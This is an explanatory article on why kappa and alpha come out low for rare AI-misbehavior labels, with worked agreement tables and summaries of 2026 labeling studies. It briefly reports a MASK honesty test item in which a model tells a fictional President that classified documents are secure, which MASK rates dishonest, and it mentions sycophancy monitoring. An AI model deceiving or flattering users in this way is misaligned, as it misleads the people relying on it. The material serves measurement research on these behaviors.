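# Kappa paradoxes when measuring agreement on rare AI misbehavior labels

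## How is agreement between reviewers measured?

Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which people who independently label the same items give them the same labels. Many of the statistics that measure it date from the 1950s to the 1970s, when psychologists and survey researchers had to show that their hand-sorted data did not depend on who sorted it. Teams that study AI systems now apply the same statistics to conversations. A reviewer reads a transcript and decides whether it contains a particular behavior, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or useful). If the reviewer decides that the behavior is present, they give the conversation a positive label, or *flag* it.

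Some of these behaviors are rare. When a label is rare, two reviewers can agree on 98% of conversations and still score about 0.3 on the standard statistics, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

### Why teams collect more than one label

Labeling projects seldom have an answer key. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that a team that already knew the right answer for every item would not need labels. A team can nearly always ask a second person to label the same items, then count how often the two labels match, so agreement is used in place of accuracy.

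*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. A transcript contains the words but not the attempt, so reviewers have no answer key for deception. In one example from MASK, a test of model honesty, the prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, mentions an incident that nobody else knows about, and has the President ask whether the documents are secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, and added stage directions about its posture and steady voice. MASK's rules count that reply as dishonest. Smith and colleagues are unsure that it is deception, since the model may have taken the prompt as a request for fiction, and two careful reviewers could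 easily label it differently.

Knowing the facts doesn't always settle how to label an answer. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), an AI monitor labels other models' answers and is given the correct answer where one exists, but its instructions forbid it to infer deceptive intent from a wrong answer alone. Smith and colleagues consider sycophancy easier to measure because it shows in behavior. Labeling it still requires judgment, because a transcript can show that a model praised a user's business plan but not whether the plan deserved the praise.

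To measure agreement, researchers have several people label the same items. In the pilot study for *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three people labeled the same 48 interactions as sycophantic, not sycophantic or indeterminate. They did not discuss any of them until they had finished, because once reviewers confer, their matches no longer show how often two people reach the same label on their own. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) collected three human labels on each of 300 responses and checked an AI judge against the majority label, which it treated as correct. Collecting one label per item is cheaper, but agreement can't be estimated from the results. This is true of the validation set in *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026), which has 12,980 conversation records with one reviewer each.

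### Reliability and validity

Agreement between reviewers is evidence that labels are reliable, meaning that another person reading the same conversation under the same instructions would give the same label. Whether the label is right is a separate question, called validity.

Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, treat reliability as a precondition for validity. If reviewers are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the labeling scheme does not suit the data. But agreement does not guarantee validity, since reviewers who share a prejudice can agree and both be wrong. For example, two reviewers who flag every reply that opens with a compliment will agree perfectly, but their labels will only record whether a reply opens with a compliment. James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus* that oversimplified guidelines can also produce agreement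 without validity.

In a simple model where two reviewers are each right with probability q and make mistakes independently, they agree on a yes-or-no label with probability q² + (1 − q)², because they match when both are right or both are wrong. The University of York teaching page *Measurement in Health and Disease* includes the derivation. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) contains a calculation of this kind for research assistants who are right 84% of the time, which gives an agreement rate of about 73%. But the formula gives the same rate for reviewers who are right only 16% of the time. Real reviewers also tend to share some mistakes because they have read the same instructions, and shared mistakes raise agreement without making anyone more accurate.

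Harvey and colleagues interviewed people who run labeling projects. Most tried for high agreement because they felt that outsiders would not accept their data without it. They acknowledged that high agreement does not guarantee correct labels.

### The two-reviewer table and raw agreement

Take 1,000 conversations that two reviewers have both read. Each reviewer flags 15 of them. Five conversations get a flag from both, and each reviewer flags ten more that the other does not. Every conversation then falls into one of four cells, which statisticians conventionally letter a to d:

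| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer flags** | a = 5 | b = 10 | 15 |
| **First reviewer does not flag** | c = 10 | d = 975 | 985 |
| **Total** | 15 | 985 | n = 1,000 |

Raw agreement is the share of conversations on which the reviewers give the same label:

raw agreement = (a + d) / n = (5 + 975) / 1,000 = 0.98

This high agreement rate is less than one percentage point above the rate two people would reach if they read nothing and each flagged 1.5% of conversations at random. Both would flag a given conversation with probability 0.015 × 0.015 = 0.000225, and both would pass over it with probability 0.985 × 0.985 = 0.970225, so they would agree on 97.045% of conversations.

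A reviewer who never flags anything would agree with the first reviewer more often than the second reviewer does, matching on 985 of the 1,000 conversations in the example here, or 98.5%. The York page gives a similar case, in which an invented observer answers "No" to everything and reaches 80% agreement with a colleague who answers "No" to 80 cases in 100. High raw agreement can even be worse than chance. Artstein and Poesio give a case in which 95% of items belong to one category, so chance alone produces 90.5% agreement and an observed 90% falls below it.

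### Cohen's kappa

The usual remedy is to subtract the agreement that chance would produce. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed the best-known version in 1960:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The top line is the agreement that the reviewers reached beyond chance, and the bottom line is the most they could have reached. For the chance term, Cohen supposed that the two reviewers label independently of each other, each at their own flag rate, meaning the share of conversations that a reviewer flags, rightly or wrongly. Both flag rates here are 1.5%, so chance agreement is the 0.97045 of the random pair above, and

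kappa = (0.98 − 0.97045) / (1 − 0.97045) = 0.00955 / 0.02955 = 0.32

The same calculation is easier to picture as a count of conversations. Out of 1,000, the reviewers would be expected to agree on 970.45 by chance, which leaves room for 29.55 more agreements. They agreed on 980, which is 9.55 more than expected by chance, or about a third of the 29.55.

Kappa is 1 when reviewers agree on everything, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often. The reviewer who never flags anything has a kappa of exactly 0, because observed and chance agreement with the first reviewer are both 98.5%. The textbook chapter *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* gives an example with two categories of similar size, where the raters agree on 75 of 100 subjects. Chance agreement is 0.49, so kappa is 0.51. Reviewers who disagree on 25% of cases can therefore have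 a higher kappa than reviewers who disagree on 2%.

Kappa depends heavily on how chance agreement is defined, and the same chapter contrasts two definitions. In one, an unsure reviewer tosses a fair coin. In the other, which is Cohen's, the reviewer labels at random but keeps to their usual flag rate. Two reviewers tossing coins would agree half the time, and using 0.5 in the formula instead of 0.97045 raises kappa from 0.32 to 0.96. The chapter also includes an objection to Cohen's definition. Multiplying the two flag rates gives a probability of agreement only if the labels are independent, and two people who have read the same transcript do not usually produce independent labels. Later coefficients, such as Gwet's AC1, keep the same formula but change the chance term.

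### Krippendorff's alpha and its relatives

Klaus Krippendorff developed his coefficient for content analysis, the systematic coding of texts, and built it on disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement in the example is 20 conversations out of 1,000, or 0.02. For expected disagreement, alpha ignores who gave which label. All the labels go into one pool, and the question is how often two labels picked at random from the pool would differ. The pool here has 2,000 labels, 30 of them positive and 1,970 negative. Two picks differ with probability 2 × 30 × 1,970 / (2,000 × 1,999) = 0.02956, so

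alpha = 1 − (0.02 / 0.02956) = 0.32

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives a shortcut for calculating alpha with two reviewers and a yes-or-no label. Here, the calculation is 1 − (1,999 × 20) / (1,970 × 30), which gives the same 0.32. Alpha also works with any number of reviewers and with missing labels, so it suits projects where not every reviewer reads every item.

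Scott's pi and Fleiss' kappa are also common. Scott's pi is calculated like kappa, but it uses the average of the two reviewers' flag rates instead of their separate rates. Both reviewers here flag 15 conversations, so it equals kappa exactly. Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi to three or more reviewers by counting the share of reviewer pairs who agree on each conversation.

For two reviewers and complete data, alpha and Cohen's kappa are only approximately equal, although James describes them as mathematically equivalent. On a rare label, the two values tend to be close. Suppose the first reviewer had flagged 25 conversations and the second had flagged only 5 of those 25. Raw agreement would still be 0.98 and alpha still 0.32, while kappa would rise slightly to 0.33.

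Real data show the same gap between raw agreement and the corrected figures. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a series of studies in which three people labeled texts. In four of them, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, raw agreement was above 85%, and alpha was below 0.45. The paper cautions that with only 100 texts, one changed label can move alpha a lot. Even with 1,000 conversations, kappa would have changed to 0.38 if the second reviewer had flagged one more of the conversations that the first reviewer flagged.

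### Terms for comparing labels with the truth

Kappa and alpha are calculated without using the truth about any conversation. Measures that do use the truth are easiest to understand where someone can check it, as in airport baggage screening. Suppose 1,000 bags go through a scanner and 10 of them contain a prohibited item. The officer pulls aside 28 bags, of which 8 contain a prohibited item and 20 are harmless.

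| Term | Meaning | At the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | The true share of cases in the whole set | 10 / 1,000 = 1% |
| Flag rate | The share that the reviewer flags, right or wrong | 28 / 1,000 = 2.8% |
| Sensitivity (or recall) | The share of true cases that the reviewer flags | 8 / 10 = 80% |
| Specificity | The share of non-cases that the reviewer leaves unflagged | 970 / 990 = 98% |
| Precision | The share of flagged items that are true cases | 8 / 28 = 29% |

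The officer catches most of the prohibited items and clears nearly all the harmless bags, yet more than two thirds of the alarms are false because so many of the bags are harmless. AI research also has examples of good sensitivity with poor precision. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) used an AI classifier to sort conversations into asking, doing and expressing. Measured against human labels, the classifier's sensitivity for "expressing" was 0.78 and its precision was 0.35.

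Reviewers of AI conversations usually can't check their labels against the truth, as an airport can by opening a bag. The two-reviewer table gives their flag rates but none of the other four quantities. If the only real cases are the five conversations that both reviewers flagged, each reviewer has a sensitivity of 100% and a precision of 33%. If the real cases are exactly the 25 conversations with at least one flag, each reviewer has a precision of 100% and a sensitivity of 60%. There may also be real cases among the 975 conversations that neither reviewer flagged. Raw agreement is 0.98 and kappa is 0.32 in every case.

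## Why is kappa low when reviewers agree on 98% of conversations?

Kappa depends on how often the reviewers agree and on how evenly the labels divide between the two categories. In 1990 Feinstein and Cicchetti described two odd results of this, which researchers now call the kappa paradoxes. Kappa can be very low when raw agreement is high, and it can go up when two reviewers flag at different rates.

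### High agreement, low kappa

Suppose that two reviewers label 1,000 conversations for something common, such as whether the user asked for advice. Both flag 490 conversations, each flags 10 that the other does not, and neither flags the remaining 490. Raw agreement is 0.98, the same as for the rare behavior in the previous section, where the four cells were 5, 10, 10 and 975. But each reviewer now flags half of the conversations, so chance agreement is 0.5 and

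kappa = (0.98 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.96

Kappa for the rare behavior was 0.32. Both pairs of reviewers disagree on 20 conversations, so the whole gap comes from the number of disagreements that chance would produce. Two people who each flag half of the conversations at random would disagree on 500 of them. Two people who each flag 1.5% at random would disagree on only about 30, because most of the time neither of them flags anything. Rearranging the formula makes the comparison direct:

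kappa = 1 − (observed disagreements / disagreements expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 − 20/500 = 0.96 for the common behavior and 1 − 20/29.55 = 0.32 for the rare one. The gap between chance agreement and perfect agreement is 0.50 for the common behavior but only 0.03 for the rare one, so the same 20 disagreements take up 4% of the gap in the first case and 68% in the second.

The table below keeps the 20 disagreements, 10 from each reviewer, and changes only how the other 980 conversations divide.

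| Both flag | Neither flags | Each reviewer's flag rate | Disagreements expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 490 | 490 | 50% | 500 | 0.96 |
| 190 | 790 | 20% | 320 | 0.94 |
| 90 | 890 | 10% | 180 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 940 | 5% | 95 | 0.79 |
| 15 | 965 | 2.5% | 48.75 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 975 | 1.5% | 29.55 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 980 | 1% | 19.8 | −0.01 |

Kappa changes little as the flag rate falls from 50% to 10%, and most of the drop comes below 5%. Because the disagreements are fixed at 20, a smaller share of the flags match as the flag rate falls. In the top row, 490 of each reviewer's 500 flags match, but in the row for the rare behavior only 5 of 15 do. Partly because rarity and the share of matching flags change together, statisticians still dispute whether the low kappa is a flaw.

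Kappa falls in the same way when most labels are positive. Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, compares two tables of 100 subjects in which the raters agree on 80 and each rater labels 10 subjects positive that the other labels negative. Kappa is 0.60 when the agreements are 40 positive and 40 negative, but 0.375 when they are 70 positive and 10 negative. If the reviewers in the rare-behavior example had both flagged 975 conversations and both left 5 unflagged, kappa would still be 0.32.

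### Unequal flag rates, higher kappa

In the earlier case where the first reviewer flags 25 conversations and the second flags only 5 of those, all 20 disagreements come from the first reviewer's extra flags, and the cells are 5, 20, 0 and 975. The behavior occurs in 2.5% of conversations according to the first reviewer's labels and 0.5% according to the second's. Yet kappa rises slightly, from 0.323 to 0.328.

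The cause is again the number of disagreements expected by chance. Two reviewers who flag independently at rates p and q disagree with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

The two rates, p and q, add up to 0.03 in both tables. Their product is largest when they are equal (0.015 × 0.015 is 0.000225, while 0.025 × 0.005 is 0.000125). Unequal rates therefore raise the number of expected disagreements, here from 29.55 to 29.75, and the 20 observed disagreements are a slightly smaller share of that number. Warrens (2010), in *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa*, proved this generally for two judges and several categories. If observed agreement is fixed, kappa is lower when the judges use the categories at similar rates than when they use them at different rates.

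Alpha stays at 0.32, because its pool of labels still contains 30 positives and 1,970 negatives.

The effect can be much larger when both labels are common. In another pair of tables from Gwet, the raters agree on 60 of 100 subjects. Kappa is 0.13 when they give 60 and 70 positive labels, and 0.26 when they give 60 and 30. Part of this rise comes instead from the second table's more even overall split between positive and negative labels. Scott's pi, which estimates chance agreement from the pooled rate alone, also rises, from 0.12 to 0.19.

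Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) distinguish two forms of the paradox in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*. The reviewers may favor the same label to different degrees, as when one flags 25 conversations and the other flags 5. They may also favor opposite labels, as in Gwet's table, where one reviewer gives 60 positive labels and the other gives 30.

Researchers disagree about whether this behavior is wrong. Gwet argues that most researchers would expect a higher score for the raters with similar totals. But in *Restricted Quasi-Independent Model Resolves Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen's Kappa*, Hertzberg, Xu and Haber (2006) point out that raters with different rates are less likely to match by chance, so the same amount of agreement is better evidence that chance didn't produce it. They conclude that an agreement index should rise with the difference in rates, and they propose one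 that does.

Hertzberg and colleagues' arithmetic is right if chance means that each reviewer labels independently at their own rate. But a team that wants to know how common a behavior is also needs to know that one reviewer flags five times as often as the other, which is visible in the flag counts but not in a kappa of 0.33. Hertzberg and colleagues mention McNemar's test as a formal check, which uses only the disagreements. If the two reviewers were equally likely to flag a conversation, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and all 20 would go the same way, as they did here, about once in 500,000 times.

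Feinstein and Cicchetti also considered repairing kappa by dividing it by the highest value that the two flag rates allow. They found that this fixes neither paradox and seems to make the one about unequal rates worse. In the example here, when both reviewers flag 15 conversations, kappa could reach 1, so the division changes nothing. When they flag 25 and 5, they can share at most 5 flags, which they already do. Kappa is then at its maximum of 0.33, so the adjusted value is 1, the score for perfect agreement, even though one reviewer flagged 20 conversations that the other did not.

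### The prevalence index and the bias index

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed two indices in 1993 that separate these effects, and recommended reporting them with kappa. In the notation of the two-reviewer table, they are

prevalence index: PI = (a − d) / n

bias index: BI = (b − c) / n

Despite its name, the prevalence index does not use the true prevalence. It measures how far one label dominates the reviewers' own judgments, from 0 when the labels are evenly divided to −1 or 1 when the reviewers give only one of them. The bias index is the difference between the two flag rates. Xie, in *Agree or Disagree?*, gives the identity that connects both indices to kappa:

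kappa = ((2 × raw agreement − 1) − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²)

For the rare behavior, PI is (5 − 975)/1,000 = −0.97 and BI is 0, so

kappa = (0.96 − 0.9409) / (1 − 0.9409) = 0.0191 / 0.0591 = 0.32

Moving all 20 disagreements to the first reviewer leaves PI unchanged and raises BI to 0.02. This adds 0.0004 to both the top and bottom of the fraction, so kappa becomes 0.0195/0.0595 = 0.33. In the table with 490 conversations in each agreeing cell, both indices are 0 and kappa is 0.96.

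As Xie observes, unless agreement is perfect, kappa falls as PI moves away from 0 and rises as BI moves away from 0. The identity squares both indices, so kappa does not depend on which label is more common or which reviewer flags more. Unequal flag rates have little effect on kappa in the rare-behavior example because BI cannot exceed the share of conversations on which the reviewers disagree. At 98% agreement, BI² is at most 0.0004, while PI² is 0.94.

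Setting both indices to 0 reduces kappa to 2 × raw agreement − 1. Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed this as a separate coefficient called prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK). For the rare behavior, PABAK is 0.96, the same as the earlier result that defined chance as coin-tossing. But PABAK is only raw agreement on a different scale, so it would also be 0.96 if the two reviewers had each flagged 10 conversations and had none in common.

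### When kappa is zero or undefined

Kappa is exactly 0 whenever one reviewer gives every conversation the same label and the other does not. Suppose that the first reviewer flags 20 conversations and the second flags none. They agree on 980 of the 1,000. Chance agreement is 0.02 × 0 + 0.98 × 1 = 0.98, which is the same as the observed agreement, so nothing remains above chance. Kappa would still be 0 if the first reviewer had flagged 400. Alpha comes out slightly negative, because it pools the labels:

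alpha = 1 − (1,999 × 20) / (1,980 × 20) = −0.01

If neither reviewer flags anything, raw agreement and chance agreement are both 1, and the formula for kappa becomes 0 divided by 0. Alpha is also undefined, because observed and expected disagreement are both 0. A team that reads 1,000 conversations and finds no deception therefore has no kappa or alpha to report.

One reviewer's label on a single conversation can move both coefficients from 0 to 1. If one reviewer in that team flags one conversation and the other flags none, raw agreement is 99.9% and both coefficients are 0. If the other reviewer then flags the same conversation, both coefficients rise to 1.

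### The paradox in AI safety data

Several AI safety papers from 2026 report this problem in their own labels. *Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026) used five AI judges to sort 6,675 harmful prompts from eight collections into requests for working code and requests for knowledge. In four of the collections, almost every prompt asked for code. *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) used three AI judges to decide whether a deliberately weak model had failed a task, and 90% to 97% of the verdicts were failures. The common label in both papers was therefore the positive one.

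The other two papers used different kinds of labels. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that summarizes Reddit posts about harms from AI. Two people checked a sample of its output and marked nearly all of it correct. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six AI judges yes-or-no questions about a chatbot's responses, including whether the chatbot had refused to answer. It almost never refused requests for automated decisions or for advice in areas such as finance, so the common label was negative.

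| Labels | Common label | Raw agreement | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young and Moody: MalwareBench prompts | Asks for code | 98.9% | Fleiss' kappa −0.006 |
| Young and Moody: RMCBench prompts | Asks for code | 97.5% | Fleiss' kappa −0.012 |
| Young and Moody: ASTRA prompts | Asks for code | 92.5% | Fleiss' kappa −0.020 |
| Young and Moody: RedCode prompts | Asks for code | 85.0% | Fleiss' kappa −0.081 |
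| Khandelwal: three pairs of judges | Model failed | 80% to 87% | Kappa −0.11 to −0.05 |
| Rowe and colleagues: factuality of summaries | Correct | 92% | Kappa 0.29 |
| Rowe and colleagues: completeness of summaries | Correct | 93% | Kappa 0.19 |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues: refusal, one judge across six languages | No refusal | 99.89% | Alpha 0.00 |

The same reviewers got much higher kappas on more evenly divided labels, even when they agreed less often. On CySecBench, where 39% of the prompts asked for code, Young and Moody found raw agreement of 84%, slightly below the figure for RedCode, and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.66. The two people in the study by Rowe and colleagues also checked whether the system had picked out the right posts, using a sample in which it had classed half the posts as harms. They agreed on 90% of these decisions, with a kappa of 0.78.

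The small negative values in the table arise when no two judges give the rare label to the same item. Fleiss' kappa then equals −p/(1 − p), where p is the rare label's share of all labels. On RedCode, all five judges agreed on 100 of the 160 prompts, and on each of the other 60 one judge chose the rare label, "knowledge". That makes 60 "knowledge" labels out of 800, or 7.5%, and −0.075/0.925 is −0.081, the published value. Young and Moody attribute the negative values to numerical instability as chance agreement approaches 1, but chance agreement on RedCode is only 0.86.

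The judges in *AdversaBench* show the same pattern. One passed a single response and the other two passed three each. Khandelwal reports a sample of 45 test prompts, but the published percentages fit only the 30 in the pilot. With 30 prompts, the percentages also imply that no two judges passed the same response. Khandelwal concludes that the judges agreed so often because failures were common, not because they read the hard cases in the same way.

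The two people who checked the 100 Reddit summaries rejected the same two as inaccurate and disagreed about eight others, which is the only split that gives both 92% agreement and a kappa of 0.292. Three other kappas in the study, on samples of 8 to 14 posts, are exactly 0 because one of the two people marked every item correct.

A few judgments can decide the result for refusal labels. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had each judge label 300 of the advice and decision responses in six languages, 1,800 labels in all, and measured each judge's consistency across languages. Command-A had 99.89% agreement with itself and an alpha of 0.00. One stray "refusal" among the 1,800 labels would produce exactly those two numbers. Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost the same agreement, 99.88%, but an alpha of 0.86. A judge could get close to that by marking one response as a refusal in all six languages and a second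 response in just one. GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer every time, so its alpha was undefined. Kappa was also undefined when Young and Moody compared their judges' majority labels with those of an earlier panel on two collections, because both panels had labeled every prompt as a request for code.

At least one low value in these papers reflects real disagreement rather than the paradox. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the six judges with one another on whether the English versions of these responses were safe, alpha was −0.04 and raw agreement was only 74%. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the responses unsafe, unlike the other judges.

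Researchers respond to the paradox in different ways. Young and Moody treat raw agreement as the better summary for their four collections in which one label dominates. Khandelwal recommends reporting disagreement by type of task alongside kappa. The judges in that study disagreed on none of the reasoning tasks, two of the tool-use tasks and five of the instruction-following tasks. Rowe and colleagues also report Gwet's AC1, which is 0.91 for factuality and 0.92 for completeness. Vishnubhotla and colleagues acknowledge that a dominant label can lower alpha even when judges usually agree, but they consider the high raw agreement more misleading because judges can reach it by giving the common answer nearly every time.

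## How often do reviewers agree on the rare cases themselves?

In the rare-behavior example, 975 of the 980 agreements are conversations that neither reviewer flagged. Raw agreement therefore says little about how often the reviewers agree that the behavior is present. In 1990 Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed replacing the single summary number with two, one for each label:

positive agreement = 2a / (2a + b + c)

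negative agreement = 2d / (2d + b + c)

For the rare behavior, where the cells are 5, 10, 10 and 975, positive agreement is 10/30 = 0.33 and negative agreement is 1,950/1,970 = 0.99.

Both figures are shares of labels. The reviewers gave 30 flags in total, 10 of them on conversations that the other reviewer also flagged. Of their 1,970 "unflagged" labels, 1,950 matched. So if one reviewer flags a conversation, there is a one in three chance that the other flagged it too, while the chance of a match is 99% when one reviewer leaves it unflagged.

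Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) point out in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* that raw agreement is an average of the two figures, weighted by how often the reviewers give each label. Only 1.5% of the labels here are flags, so agreement on flags contributes just 0.015 × 0.33 = 0.005 to the raw agreement of 0.98.

Some studies use the Jaccard coefficient, a / (a + b + c), which is the share of conversations flagged by at least one reviewer that were flagged by both. Here it is 5/25 = 0.20. It can be calculated from positive agreement (0.33 / (2 − 0.33) = 0.20), so it adds no information. It is lower than positive agreement unless both are 0 or 1. Vanbelle and colleagues warn that one medical author called it "the proportion of agreement", which is easy to confuse with raw agreement.

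### The same number as an F1 score

Machine-learning researchers use positive agreement under another name. The F1 score, a standard measure of how well a classifier finds positive cases, combines precision and recall. To calculate it for two reviewers, treat the second reviewer's labels as correct. The first reviewer's precision is then a / (a + b), the share of their flags that the second reviewer shares, and their recall is a / (a + c), the share of the second reviewer's flags that they found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

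F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2a / (2a + b + c)

Treating the first reviewer as correct instead of the second swaps precision and recall, which leaves F1 unchanged. The average F1 among pairs of experts therefore equals their average positive agreement, as Hripcsak (2005) notes in *Agreement, the F-Measure, and Reliability in Information Retrieval*.

Positive agreement between two reviewers is a fair standard for an AI monitor. If two reviewers have a positive agreement of 0.33, a monitor with an F1 of 0.33 against one of them matches that person's flags as well as the other reviewer does. The monitor's low score may be due as much to the difficulty of the labels as to the monitor itself.

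Like kappa, F1 can hide a large difference in how many conversations reviewers flag. If the first reviewer flags 25 conversations and the second flags only 5, all among those 25, the first reviewer has 20% precision and 100% recall measured against the second, but F1 is again 0.33.

The formula doesn't include d, the number of conversations that neither reviewer flagged, so it is useful when nobody can count the negatives. Evans (2025), in *F-measure*, gives the example of two raters who mark parts of a text. If two reviewers highlight the deceptive passages in a transcript, there is no fixed number of passages they both left unmarked, so they can calculate positive agreement but not kappa.

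### Kappa is almost the same number when the label is rare

Suppose that both reviewers flag a share p of the conversations, and write PA for positive agreement. A share 1 − PA of each reviewer's flags go unmatched, so the reviewers disagree on 2p(1 − PA) of all conversations. If they flagged independently, they would disagree on 2p(1 − p). Kappa is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, so

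kappa = 1 − 2p(1 − PA) / 2p(1 − p) = (PA − p) / (1 − p)

In the example, this is (0.333 − 0.015) / (1 − 0.015) = 0.32, the same value as before.

The p in the formula is the positive agreement that chance would produce, because a reviewer who flags 1.5% of conversations at random will match 1.5% of a colleague's flags. Kappa is therefore the chance-corrected form of positive agreement as well as of raw agreement. Fleiss showed this in 1975, according to *Some Relations Between Similarity Coefficients* (2007). *On Similarity Coefficients for 2 × 2 Tables and Correction for Chance* (Warrens, 2008) extended the result by showing that raw and positive agreement become the same coefficient after correction, whichever definition of chance is used.

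When p is small, correcting for chance makes little difference. Positive agreement and kappa can differ by at most p / (1 − p), which is 0.015 for the rare behavior. The table shows the earlier cases with 20 disagreements in 1,000 conversations, where each reviewer flagged 10 that the other didn't.

| Each reviewer's flag rate | Positive agreement | Negative agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
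| 10% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| 2.5% | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| 1.5% | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 0.00 | 0.99 | −0.01 |

A kappa of 0.32 on a rare label therefore means that about a third of each reviewer's flags match, if the two reviewers flag at similar rates. Adding conversations that neither reviewer flags does not lower kappa. If the reviewers read another 9,000 conversations and flagged none of them, raw agreement would rise to 99.8% and kappa would rise from 0.32 to 0.33, while positive agreement would stay at 0.33.

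Evans shows the same thing with a table in which a, b and c are 227, 31 and 50, which gives a positive agreement of 0.849. Kappa rises from 0.675 to 0.848 as Evans increases d from 192 to 39,992. *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* (Carpentier, Combescure and colleagues, 2017) uses this limit for medical images, where radiologists record the abnormalities they find but not the countless places where they find none.

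The formula also makes published kappas easier to interpret. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) reports agreement separately for several types of failed conversation. For "the drift", raw agreement is 0.94 and kappa is 0.32. If the annotators used the label about equally often, those figures imply a flag rate just under 5% and a positive agreement of about 0.35. For "the death spiral", raw agreement is 0.99 and kappa is 0.80, so about four in five flags matched.

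*Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) found kappas near 0 for four rare labels, including references to memory and offers of support, although its two human annotators agreed on more than 93% of items. The paper attributes this to the kappa paradox and leaves the four labels out of its average kappa, which is 0.62 for the other eight. But a kappa near 0 on a rare label means the annotators agreed on almost none of the items that either of them flagged. With only 100 to 150 items per label, there may have been just a handful of flags, so the result is weak evidence that the labels are bad and no evidence that they are good.

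### The argument from clinical practice

Doctors who read X-rays face the same choice of statistics. In a study of rheumatoid arthritis, rheumatologists looked at pairs of X-rays from 46 patients and judged whether joint damage had progressed. Raw agreement was higher when they knew which X-ray came first, but kappa was higher when they didn't, so it was unclear which procedure was better. The study did not publish its full tables, so de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, made up two that resemble its results:

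| | Order known | Order unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Both see progression | 33 | 13 |
| Only one sees progression | 8 | 8 |
| Neither sees progression | 5 | 25 |
| Raw agreement | 0.826 | 0.826 |
| Kappa | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Positive agreement | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Negative agreement | 0.56 | 0.86 |

The doctors disagree about 8 patients in both tables. Kappa is lower when they know the order because they then see progression in 80% of patients.

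De Vet and colleagues argue that kappa is a relative measure because it compares disagreement with the variation among the patients in the sample. They give the analogy of a scale accurate to within half a kilogram, which can tell adults apart by weight but not newborn babies, although its error is the same for both. A doctor with one patient wants an absolute measure of how likely a colleague is to make the same diagnosis. Positive agreement gives that probability when the doctor sees progression, and negative agreement gives it when the patient's joints look stable. De Vet and colleagues want both figures because the two diagnoses have different consequences for the patient.

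They object to kappa only for decisions about individuals. They still recommend measures like kappa for judging whether a test can pick out the abnormal cases in a large population. Searching thousands of AI conversations for deception is closer to that kind of screening, but a reviewer deciding whether to act on one flagged conversation is in a position closer to the doctor's.

For a rare label, kappa and positive agreement have similar values. Even in the X-ray example, the kappa of 0.45 is much closer to agreement on the less common diagnosis, "no progression" (0.56), than to agreement on the common one (0.89). Positive agreement is easier for a team to explain because they don't have to define chance agreement.

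### Three or more reviewers

With more reviewers, positive agreement is the probability that, if one reviewer has flagged a conversation, another reviewer picked at random has flagged it too. If R reviewers read every conversation and m of them flag a particular one, the formula is

positive agreement = sum of m(m − 1) / ((R − 1) × sum of m)

where both sums run over all conversations.

Suppose a third reviewer also flags 15 conversations: 4 of the 5 that both colleagues flagged, 6 of the 20 that only one colleague flagged, and 5 new ones. Four conversations now have three flags, 7 have two and 19 have one. The numerator of positive agreement is 4 × 6 + 7 × 2 = 38 and the denominator is 2 × 45 = 90, so positive agreement is 0.42. The formula that links positive agreement to kappa still works and gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.41.

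A team could instead calculate positive agreement for each pair of reviewers and take the average. The two methods give the same result when all reviewers flag equally often, but not otherwise. Vanbelle and colleagues illustrate this with five obstetricians who classified 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. The average over pairs is 0.69, and the pooled formula gives 0.66. One obstetrician called 12 recordings abnormal, while the others each called 6 to 9 abnormal. Without that obstetrician, both methods give 0.83.

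Vanbelle and colleagues prefer the pooled formula, partly because it allows a standard calculation of the margin of error, which is wide here (0.47 to 0.86 for all five obstetricians). But the choice of formula changed the result by only 0.03, while leaving out one person changed it by 0.14 or more, so looking at the pairs separately is worthwhile before reporting a single figure.

### What positive agreement leaves out

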